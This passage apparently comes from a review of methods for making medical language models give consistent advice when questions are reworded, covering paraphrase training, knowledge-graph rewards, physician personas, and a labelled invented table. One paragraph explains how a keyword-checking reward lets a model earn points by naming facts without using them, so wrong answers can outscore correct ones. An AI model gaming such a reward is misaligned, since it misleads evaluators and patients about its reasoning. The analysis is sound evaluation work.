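Newer general models might benefit from similar training. *PSF-Med* (2026) reports flip rates of 19.3% for GPT-5-mini and 22.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on reworded X-ray questions. Those were the 500 questions on which the tested models flipped most, so the rates would be lower on ordinary questions.

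The two wordings in each training pair must mean the same thing. "Is there a pneumothorax?" and "Can you rule out a pneumothorax?" are about the same finding but need opposite answers. A training set that treated them as equivalent would teach the model to make mistakes.

### Training on reasoning that a computer can check

A different approach rewards a model for using the right medical facts. Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, built exam questions from a database of medical relations, such as which symptom a disease causes. Each question comes with the chain of facts that leads to the answer. They first trained Qwen3-14B (2025) on 19,660 worked examples, then trained it on another 5,000 questions, rewarding correct answers and reasoning that mentioned the facts in the chain.

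The model's accuracy fell by 1.17 points, from 83.62% to 82.45%, when the researchers shuffled the wrong options. This is weak evidence that the reward made the model less sensitive to order, because a version trained only on worked examples lost slightly less, 1.04 points, and the paper doesn't report the loss for the untrained model. The shuffling also left the correct option's letter unchanged, so the test could not detect a model that had learned to favour that letter.

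The reward can also favor wrong answers over correct ones. A correct answer earns 0.1 and a wrong one loses 1, but naming everything in the chain earns up to 1.5. A wrong answer that names everything therefore scores 0.5, more than a correct answer that names nothing. The program checks only whether the words appear in the reasoning, so a model could earn the points for naming without using the facts properly.

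### Instructions and medical roles

Adding an instruction to the prompt is easy, but the evidence that it helps is poor. In the test by Singh and colleagues, an instruction to ignore the patient's language style and cultural framing narrowed the gap by 1.3 points. Nearly all of this came from lower accuracy on the clinician's version, so patients gained almost nothing. The researchers tried only one wording of the instruction, and larger models may follow it better.

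Telling the model to act as a doctor can help or harm. *The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested MedGemma-27B, from 2025, and four versions of HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical reasoning model from 2024. The models had to decide whether patients should stay at home, get routine care or go to an emergency department. Some prompts began by telling the model that it was an emergency physician or nurse.

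These roles raised accuracy by up to about 20 points for 1,466 emergency patients with a suspected stroke or mini-stroke, but lowered it by around 10 points in 201 routine cases. The medical roles also made the models choose emergency care more often. This would raise accuracy when most patients need emergency care and lower it when most don't, even if the models' medical judgement stayed the same.

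Abdullahi and colleagues found that telling a model to act as a cautious physician did not reliably make its advice more cautious. MedGemma chose emergency care for 85% of patients when told to be cautious and 87% when told to be bold. The researchers did not reword the cases, so their results don't show whether giving a model a medical role makes its advice less sensitive to wording.

Hariprasad (2024) varied the phrasing and found that asking small models to answer as a practising physician lowered accuracy on every exam, by as much as 21.5 points for Phi-3 Mini. However, the software cut off each answer after ten tokens, so a model that began its answer in character may have run out of space before choosing an option.

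### Keeping the model sensitive to clinical changes

A model whose advice stays the same when the wording changes may also give the same advice when the patient's condition changes. Researchers therefore need to test each remedy on both kinds of change. The table uses the back pain example again, with invented results for 100 patients.

| Invented result | No remedy | Remedy A | Remedy B |
|---|---|---|---|
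| Advice changes after typos (ideally 0) | 12 | 2 | 5 |
| Advice changes to emergency care after new numbness and trouble passing urine (ideally 100) | 90 | 60 | 90 |

Remedy A looks better if the researchers test only typos, but it misses 30 more emergencies than Remedy B. None of the experiments on remedies described here tested how models respond when clinical details change. The experiments that measured accuracy could detect a model that gave everyone the same answer, but not one that overlooked a new warning sign in an otherwise familiar case.

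Voting carries this risk because it discards minority answers, even when two of five versions lead the model to recommend emergency care. The service could instead send the patient to hospital whenever any version produces that advice, but this would cause more false alarms. If each version has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance that at least one of the five versions produces one is 23%.
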